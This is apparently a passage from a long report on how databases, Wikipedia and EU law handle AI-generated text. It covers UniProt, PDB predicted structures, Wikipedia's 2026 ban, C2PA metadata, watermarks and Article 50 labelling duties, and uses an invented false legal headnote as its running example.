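Blum and colleagues also trained a smaller model to imitate GPT-4's descriptions. When five curators compared descriptions from the two models for 56 families, they preferred GPT-4's 54.5 per cent of the time and the smaller model's 45.5 per cent. The curators saw only the descriptions, so their preferences mostly reflect which ones read better to an expert and are weak evidence of accuracy. The smaller model may have learned GPT-4's mistakes along with its style.

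The boundary between UniProt's reviewed and unreviewed entries may also become less clear. Bateman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that UniProt was testing language models that summarise papers, with the aim of adding to both kinds of entry. Separate evidence codes for AI-written statements would then matter more than the label on the whole entry.

### Predicted structures at the Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) stores the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. For many years it accepted theoretical models, which scientists calculate without measuring the protein itself. It moved these out of the main archive in July 2002, according to RCSB PDB's *Access to Legacy Theoretical Models*, and stopped accepting new ones on 15 October 2006.

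*Outcome of a Workshop on Archiving Structural Models of Biological Macromolecules* (Berman, Burley and colleagues, 2006) reports the discussion behind the second decision. The participants acknowledged that the line between experimental structures and theoretical models is blurry, because even an experimental structure is a model fitted to measurements. But theoretical models already far outnumbered experimental structures, and the participants could not agree on how to judge the quality of theoretical models. They decided unanimously that the PDB should accept only structures based substantially on experiments, and recommended a separate public archive for the rest.

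The partnership that manages the Protein Data Bank still rejects purely computed structures, but it accepts those that combine experiments with computation (wwPDB, 2025). It also requires scientists to submit their experimental data, such as X-ray measurements, so reviewers don't have to guess from a structure's appearance whether a computer predicted it.

AI has since made predictions far more accurate and plentiful. *ModelArchive* (Tauriello, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate database with more than 600,000 computed models. The PDB's American website also shows predictions, mostly from Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. In October 2025 it offered more than a million, alongside over 230,000 experimental structures (Liang and Zardecki, 2025, *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*).

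RCSB PDB's *Overview* explains that searches leave out predicted structures unless the user asks for them. Experimental structures have a dark blue flask icon, while predictions have a light blue computer icon and a confidence score. The search setting is probably the more important safeguard, because people can overlook an icon. CanLII, by contrast, is adding AI summaries to the index that its ordinary searches use.

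Keeping predictions separate from experimental structures also protects the data that developers need for future models. Liang and Zardecki note that the breakthroughs in structure prediction depended on the PDB's experimental structures. If the archive had mixed in a million unmarked predictions, later models would have learned from earlier models' mistakes, and researchers would have had trouble testing them against real measurements.

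### Wikipedia's ban and its exceptions

Wikipedia can't easily copy the PDB's approach because a protein structure is a complete record with one origin, while a Wikipedia paragraph may have a dozen authors, including one who used a chatbot.

Wikipedia's editors first targeted the most obvious cases. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to delete some AI-written pages without the usual week of discussion. The page must show clear signs that no person reviewed it, such as references to works that do not exist or a chatbot's remarks to its user. These signs are narrow enough to make wrong deletions unlikely. But anyone can get around the rule by removing the chatbot's remarks and checking that the references exist, and the text may still misrepresent what those references say.

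Editors also objected to AI text that came with a label. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, halted a trial of labelled AI-written summaries at the top of articles. Critics quoted by the website RightThisMinute called the tool a "ghastly idea" that would "erode trust". The summaries were separate from the articles, but many readers look only at the top of a page, so they could have read the summary instead of the editors' own introduction.

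A broader Wikipedia ban followed on 20 March 2026. The previous guideline only stopped people from using AI to write new articles from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The new rule bars editors from using language models to write or rewrite the content of new or existing articles. It passed by 40 votes to 2, according to Quartz.

The rule has two exceptions. Editors may use AI to suggest basic corrections to their own writing if they review the changes and the model adds no content. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the accompanying warning that a model may go further than the editor asked and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text. Editors may also use AI to translate articles from other Wikipedias if they know the original language well enough to check the result.

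The translation exception leaves a possible gap, because the ban applies only to English Wikipedia. If someone used AI to write an article for an edition that allows it, an English editor could translate the article accurately and still import its errors. Checking the translation against the original would not reveal these errors, so the editor would also have to check the article's sources.

### Arguments for and against a ban

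The main argument for the ban is that AI text often breaks Wikipedia's core rules, which require reliable sources for what an article states. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a practical reason as well, that more and more reports to administrators concerned AI and "editors were being overwhelmed".

One objection to Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated text is that the site already forbade unsupported statements, so editors could have removed bad AI text without banning good AI text too. Someone who asks a model for a draft and checks every sentence may produce a better article than a careless person writing alone, yet the ban excludes the checked draft and allows the careless article until someone notices its mistakes.

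That is a real loss, but the old rules required editors to find the errors one by one. A model can write an article with 20 references in a minute. If each reference takes three minutes to check, a volunteer needs an hour to review the article, and 50 such articles a day would take 50 hours. A ban lets editors reject a page as soon as they have good evidence that AI wrote it, and returns the work of checking to the person who wants to add the text.

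Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026) reports an administrator's view that editors agreed something had to change, but earlier proposals for a ban failed because editors found them too vague or too rigid. The exceptions for corrections and translation probably helped the final version pass, but they also make enforcement harder because a suspiciously smooth paragraph may be a permitted correction.

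### The cost of each approach

Keeping reviewed and unreviewed entries separate leaves a huge backlog. In January 2026 UniProt had 202.6 million unreviewed entries and 574,627 reviewed ones, about 350 to one (UniProt 2026). By November the reviewed part had grown by 1,446 entries. Even if UniProt cut the unreviewed part to about 140 million, reviewing them all at that pace would take more than 70,000 years. Curators also update existing entries, so that pace understates their work, but people will clearly never read most of the machine-made entries.

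UniProt has responded by removing entries. UniProt (2025) announced that it would keep reviewed entries, proteins from selected reference proteomes (sets of proteins that represent a species), and unreviewed entries with important evidence such as a 3D structure. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, calculate that UniProt removed about 126 million entries in 2025 and had marked another 59 million for removal in 2026. The removed sequences remain in a separate archive, but ordinary searches no longer find them.

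The removals reduce repetition more directly than error, since a wrong label can remain on a protein from a reference proteome. They also affect some forms of life much more than others. UniProt planned to keep 62.5 per cent of the entries for eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals, but only 22.6 per cent of those for archaea, single-celled organisms that often live in extreme environments. A biologist comparing distant branches of life could miss an important protein because its entry is no longer in the main database.

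Wikipedia avoids this kind of backlog, but its editors can enforce the ban only if they can recognise AI text. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new articles are AI-written, and reviewers judging by style flag 40 of them and 2 per cent of the human-written ones. They would wrongly flag 19 articles, nearly a third of the 59 flagged. Quartz reports that the guidelines warn against acting on style alone, because some people naturally write like a language model.

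Reviewers therefore need other evidence, most usefully evidence that the sources support the text. Wikipedia could ask anyone who writes a new article to supply a short quotation from the source for each important claim, much as the PDB asks for experimental data. People could invent quotations, but a reviewer with access to the source could check one in seconds, without deciding whether a person or a machine wrote the article.

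## Proposals for labelling the origin of text

Wikipedia's editors have to guess whether AI wrote a paragraph, because nothing in the text records its origin. Several proposals would attach that information when the text is created. Most of them work well enough on the page where the text first appears, but keeping the information attached is harder when someone copies the text.

The false summary of *Arden v. Pell*, which has "reversed" where the opinion has "affirmed", can serve as the test for labelling proposals. A database displays the summary, a lawyer pastes it into a brief, a judge quotes one sentence of it in an order, and a crawler copies the database page for a training set.

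The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed current rules. Independent experts drafted it to help companies comply with the AI Act, and signing it is voluntary. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories on 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored with a text, such as its author and date. C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, adds a digital signature to this metadata so that people can detect tampering. In C2PA's *Content Credentials*, an "assertion" is a statement about the file, for example that a certain AI system wrote it. Software combines the assertions into a "claim" and signs it. The assertions, claim and signature together form a "manifest".

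To sign a text, a program calculates a short number from it, called a hash, and signs that number with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can repeat the calculation and check the signature. If someone changes "affirmed" to "reversed" in a signed summary, the hash changes and the check fails. The check does not detect an error that was already in the summary when the publisher signed it.

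A PDF or a web page has room for a manifest. Plain text, such as the contents of a chat window, does not, so C2PA hides the manifest in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 of these characters, called "variation selectors". C2PA writes out the manifest byte by byte, using one selector for each of the 256 possible values of a byte (Constable and Hadley, 2026, *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*). According to the software package *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, these characters persist when someone copies and pastes the text.

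Constable and Hadley, who work on Unicode, object that C2PA uses valid characters in a way the Unicode standard does not allow, though they concede that the scheme is unlikely to disrupt searching. The size of the manifest is a more practical problem, since one of 5,000 bytes, for example, would add about 5,000 invisible characters to a headnote of 800 visible ones. A program that cleans unusual characters out of text would also delete them all without leaving a trace.

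The EU code avoids the dispute by requiring signed metadata for text in formats such as PDF, Word and HTML, but treating plain text as unable to carry any. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, argues that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's requirements for signed metadata.

C2PA also lets publishers keep manifests in a separate repository when a format can't hold them. This would suit a legal database, which already stores a record for every case. But someone who finds a copy of the *Arden* summary outside the database would need a way to look up its manifest.

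### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so it needs no hidden characters. In one simple design, a secret rule divides the possible next tokens into two equal groups at each step, and the model chooses more often from one of them. A detector uses the rule to count how many tokens came from the favoured group.

If ordinary text takes half of its tokens from the favoured group and watermarked text takes 60 per cent, a 200-token passage would contain about 120 favoured tokens if the model wrote it and 100 if a person did. Ordinary text would reach 120 by chance only about 0.3 per cent of the time, but that is still about 3,000 false alarms in a million human-written passages. In a 50-token passage, the expected counts would be 30 and 25, and ordinary text would reach 30 about 10 per cent of the time.

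Real watermarks may perform better or worse, but all of them need enough text to work. The code requires a watermark only in plain text longer than 200 tokens, because Bontcheva and colleagues consider shorter passages too hard to mark reliably. West limits headnotes to 800 characters, or about 200 tokens, so most AI headnotes within that limit would be exempt. The two-sentence summaries in CanLII's search results, which many users read first, would also be exempt.

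Legal writing probably makes watermarking even harder. A good headnote stays close to the court's language, which leaves the model few choices of wording. It can't, for example, replace "affirmed" with another word to strengthen the watermark.

A detector normally recognises only the watermarks it was built for, so someone checking an unidentified paragraph may have to try several companies' detectors. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's guide to the code, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. For plain text, companies may restrict the detector to verified experts, because a weak result could mislead the public. The code's examples of experts include regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. Courts, lawyers and legal publishers are not listed but might still qualify.

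### Detectors that need no mark

Other programs search unmarked text for features typical of AI writing. The code calls this "forensic detection" and makes it optional, because in June 2026 its drafters did not consider the technique mature enough to meet the law's requirements. A company that offers such a detector may also restrict access to its results.

The code gives no error rates for these detectors. Until recognised benchmarks exist, it lets companies test their marking and detection systems against internal benchmarks, which makes their results hard to compare. A legal publisher should therefore be wary of using a detector to decide which headnotes to delete. It can establish authorship much more easily by recording who wrote each of its headnotes at the time of writing.

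### A record for one headnote

The code encourages companies to record the name of the AI system, its provider and when the text was written. They may add the model and its version. If the system changed an existing text, the code also encourages noting the type of change. These details show what system wrote the text, but they are not enough for a publisher that wants to find and correct mistakes.

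The table shows an invented record for an AI headnote to *Arden*, written by a fictional model called Lexwriter.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Headnote number | H-48213 |
| Text | "Award of double the deposit reversed where landlord gave no written reasons." |
| Passages used | Appeal opinion, paragraphs 31 to 34 |
| Writer | Lexwriter, version 4.1, with prompt version 12 |
| Written | 3 March 2026, 14:05 |
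| Human reviewer | None |
| Court's order | "The appeal is dismissed" (paragraph 52) |
| Copies sent to | Search index; two licensees |
| Status | Current |

A simple program could catch this error by comparing "reversed" with "The appeal is dismissed". According to the record, the model worked from paragraphs 31 to 34. The court announced the result in paragraph 52, so the model may have guessed the outcome.

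A single record for the whole headnote is still fairly crude, because the statement about written reasons may be correct even though the stated outcome is wrong. A publisher could give each statement its own source, much as UniProt attaches an evidence code to individual statements. This would take more storage but little human work if the software filled in most fields.

The reviewer field is the easiest to get wrong. An editor with 200 headnotes to approve by Friday can click "reviewed" without opening any of the opinions. A publisher could make the field more informative by asking the editor to select the passage that supports the outcome, which is hard to do without opening the opinion.

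When someone copies a headnote from the database, its record stays behind, but the headnote number is short enough to include with the copied text. The site could add "H-48213" automatically, as some sites add a link. The number would survive printing and scanning, so a judge's clerk could look it up and see that the publisher had since corrected the headnote.

### Signing the opinion

Publishers can also authenticate the primary text and leave the summaries unmarked. The Government Publishing Office already digitally signs some of the US Supreme Court's files, and a model law encourages American states to protect their legal texts.

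In 2011 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, published the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, states were putting laws, rules and court decisions online, and some had stopped printing important material, so readers needed to know whether an online copy was official and unaltered.

The Act requires a publisher that designates an electronic record as official to give users a way to confirm that their copy matches it, to preserve the record, and to keep it available to the public. Courts presume that an authenticated copy is accurate, and anyone who disputes this has to show that it is probably not authentic. The presumption also covers records from other states with a similar law. The Act does not prescribe a technology, so a state can use digital signatures or another method.

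At least 19 jurisdictions have adopted the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act, starting with California and Colorado in 2012. Montana's governor signed *HB 111* (Montana Legislature, 2025) in April 2025, and Arkansas's version (Justia, *Uniform Electronic Legal Materials Act*, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. But passing the Act does not by itself make a state's online code official. Wikipedia's article *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* lists only six adopting jurisdictions that had designated their digital statutes as official by 2025: Ohio, Minnesota, Iowa, Hawaii, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands.

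Cost may be one reason, although the estimates are modest. The American Association of Law Libraries' *UELMA Enactments* lists California's estimate as $135,000 to $165,000 for setup and $40,000 to $70,000 a year after that. Colorado expected to spend about $199,000, and Arizona expected no fiscal impact.

The same list shows a larger gap for a case such as *Arden*. Arizona, California and Colorado apply the Act to their constitutions and statutes, and Colorado also applies it to agency rules, but none of the three applies it to court opinions. If *Arden* came from one of these states, the Act would not require anyone to authenticate it.

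A signed opinion would help a reader who doubts the summary, because it would prove that "affirmed" is the court's own word. It would not stop anyone from relying on the summary or expose an error that the court had adopted. The Georgia divorce order, for example, cited two invented cases, and a signature would only have confirmed that the judge had signed it.

### How far each proposal follows the copy

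The table applies the proposals to the false summary of *Arden*, assuming that it is longer than 200 tokens.

| Proposal | Displayed in the database | Pasted whole into a brief | One sentence quoted in an order | Scraped for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Present | Lost unless the lawyer copies it | Lost | Kept if the scraper saves it with the text |
| Signed metadata | Present if the site attaches it | May survive in invisible characters | Lost | Lost if cleaning removes it |
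| Watermark | Detectable with the right tool | Probably detectable | Too short | Detectable if the text stays whole |
| Publisher's record | Available | Available if the headnote number travels | Available if the number travels | Available if the number travels |
| Signed opinion | Confirms the true outcome | Confirms it if someone looks | Confirms it if someone looks | No effect unless the opinion is also in the data |

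Labels are hardest to preserve in the judge's order. Only the headnote number has much chance of appearing there, and a judge might well leave it out.

All of this assumes that people copy the text word for word. A lawyer who reads the summary and writes that the appeal court rejected double recovery repeats the error but leaves no mark to detect. If an AI tool rewrites the summary, the new text might carry a record of the old one, because signatories to the code promise to keep existing metadata where this is technically feasible. That promise does not apply to watermarks, and it makes no difference when the summary arrives as plain text with no metadata.

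### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, who put AI systems on the market or into use under their own names, to ensure that the text their systems write has a machine-readable mark. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must put a visible label on AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. A legal publisher that builds its own summarising tool can be both a provider and a deployer.

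Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an AI summary needs a mark because summarising can change the meaning of the text. Standard editing, such as correcting grammar or polishing style, needs no mark, and neither does AI translation. Exempting translation is a strange choice for legal texts, since a bad translation can turn "affirmed" into "reversed" as easily as a bad summary can.

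Two other exceptions matter for databases. Providers do not have to mark very short outputs, such as single words and data labels, so an AI-written "overruled" in a citator would presumably be exempt. They also do not have to mark text that passes only between machines. A publisher could therefore use unmarked AI summaries in its search index as long as nobody sees them, even though they would affect which cases people find.

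The visible label has a narrower scope. Under the guidelines, text in a subscription service counts as published, and the administration of justice is a matter of public interest. A stored summary of *Arden* would probably qualify, although a publisher might argue that a routine ruling on a late filing does not merit public debate. A summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it is not published, so it needs no visible label, but the chatbot's provider still has to mark it.

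The law can also apply to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. It is less clear whether it applies to a service such as CanLII, which is meant for Canadians but publishes summaries that anyone in Europe can read. The guidelines exclude foreign deployers whose text reaches Europe through channels they could not foresee or control, but this exclusion is unlikely to cover a public website.

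### A headnote that an editor has reviewed

An AI headnote needs no visible label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Under the European Commission's interpretation, the reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, including the facts. A spelling check or a review by another AI system is not enough. The publisher must also make the identity and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find.

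An editor who compared the *Arden* headnote with the opinion would meet this test and would very likely have noticed the error. LexisNexis's promise of oversight could mean that an editor reads only a monthly sample, which would probably meet the test only for the headnotes in that sample.

The exception ends if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text. If a program shortens a reviewed headnote for the search results, the short version needs either a new review or a label. This is sensible because the shortening could remove the condition that made the headnote correct.

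The duty to mark AI output has no exception for human review, so it applies even to a carefully reviewed AI-generated headnote. If the headnote is long enough, it would have a watermark that software can detect but no label that a reader can see. If the editor rewrote most of it, the watermark might disappear.

There is a reasonable case for the exception. A named editor who answers for the text may be worth more to readers than a label, and publishers have a reason to pay for review if it lets them drop the label. But the exception is hard to enforce. Freshfields points out that publishers must document their review procedures but need not record each review. If someone complained about *Arden*, a regulator might find a good policy but no evidence that anyone had followed it in that case.

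### Dates and fines

The duties in Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the European Union published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that gave some providers more time. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers of systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the systems' output. The extension did not cover newer systems or visible labels. It has now ended, so both duties are fully in force. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

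Publishers don't have to label text that AI generated before 2 August, though the Commission encourages them to. Lexum had listed more than 950,000 AI summaries by the spring, and CanLII labels them even though the law doesn't apply to it and would exempt these summaries if it did.

The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, and it could take a different view of headnotes.

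### Collections from before generative AI

If a collection predates generative AI, nobody needs to work out which parts a language model wrote. A copy of CanLII from March 2023, for example, would contain none of the AI summaries that Lexum began producing the following month. A library could preserve such a copy for developers to train models on or compare with newer text.

The main weakness of relying on an old copy of a database is that the law changes. If *Birch v. Cole* overruled *Arden* in 2024, the old copy would still present *Arden* as good law, and a tenant who relied on *Arden* would lose. The same problem arises in science when a later experiment contradicts an earlier one.

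A library could keep the old material fixed and add new opinions from the courts' own files, leaving out later summaries. This would keep the law current, but it would bring in any AI errors that judges had adopted. Old text also has errors, such as the misleading headnote to *Santa Clara* and the wrong labels that programs copied between proteins.

People also need to trust a file's date. C2PA describes signed time-stamps that prove a file existed at a given time. If a library stamps its 2023 files now, it can later prove that they haven't changed since the stamping, but it can't rule out changes made in the three years before.

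### A true label on a false summary

The main objection to all these labels is that they show where a text came from, not whether it is right. The false summary of *Arden* could have a valid signature, a detectable watermark and a prominent "AI-generated" label. The code's drafters accept this limit and describe the visible label as a way to inform people about artificial origin, not trustworthiness.

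How much a reader learns from a label depends on how common the label is. Suppose 80 per cent of the headnotes in a database are AI-written, and 3 per cent of those contain an error, compared with 1 per cent of the human-written ones. Without labels, a reader would expect errors in 2.6 per cent of headnotes. An AI label raises that to 3 per cent, which gives the reader little reason to behave differently. The absence of a label is more informative because it lowers the expected rate to 1 per cent, but it may also persuade people to skip reading the opinion itself.

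There is little evidence on whether readers heed labels. The EU tested several designs for its icon with people in several member states. Bontcheva and colleagues report that people noticed all the designs easily, but that icons with a word such as "modified" were significantly clearer than those without. The code therefore offers a basic icon and versions marked "AI generated" and "AI modified".

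The tests measured whether people noticed and understood the icons, and how the icons affected trust. The code does not report whether anyone then checked the content, which is what matters for *Arden*. A more useful experiment would give lawyers the false summary, label it for half of them, and count how many in each group opened the opinion.

The better reply to the objection is that knowing a text's origin helps a publisher decide what to check, exclude or recall. Suppose a publisher with 950,000 AI summaries discovers the mistake in *Arden* and traces it to prompt version 12, which was used to write 20,000 of them. Checking those 20,000 at half an hour each would take 10,000 hours, while checking the whole collection would take 475,000. If the records also show that only 3,000 of the 20,000 describe appeals, where this mistake can occur, checking would take 1,500 hours. The publisher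 could hide those 3,000 summaries the same afternoon and tell its licensees to do the same.

A plain "AI-generated" label would not make this possible, because it would be the same on all 950,000 summaries. The publisher would need a record of the model, prompt version and source passages used for each summary, most of which the code leaves optional or does not mention.
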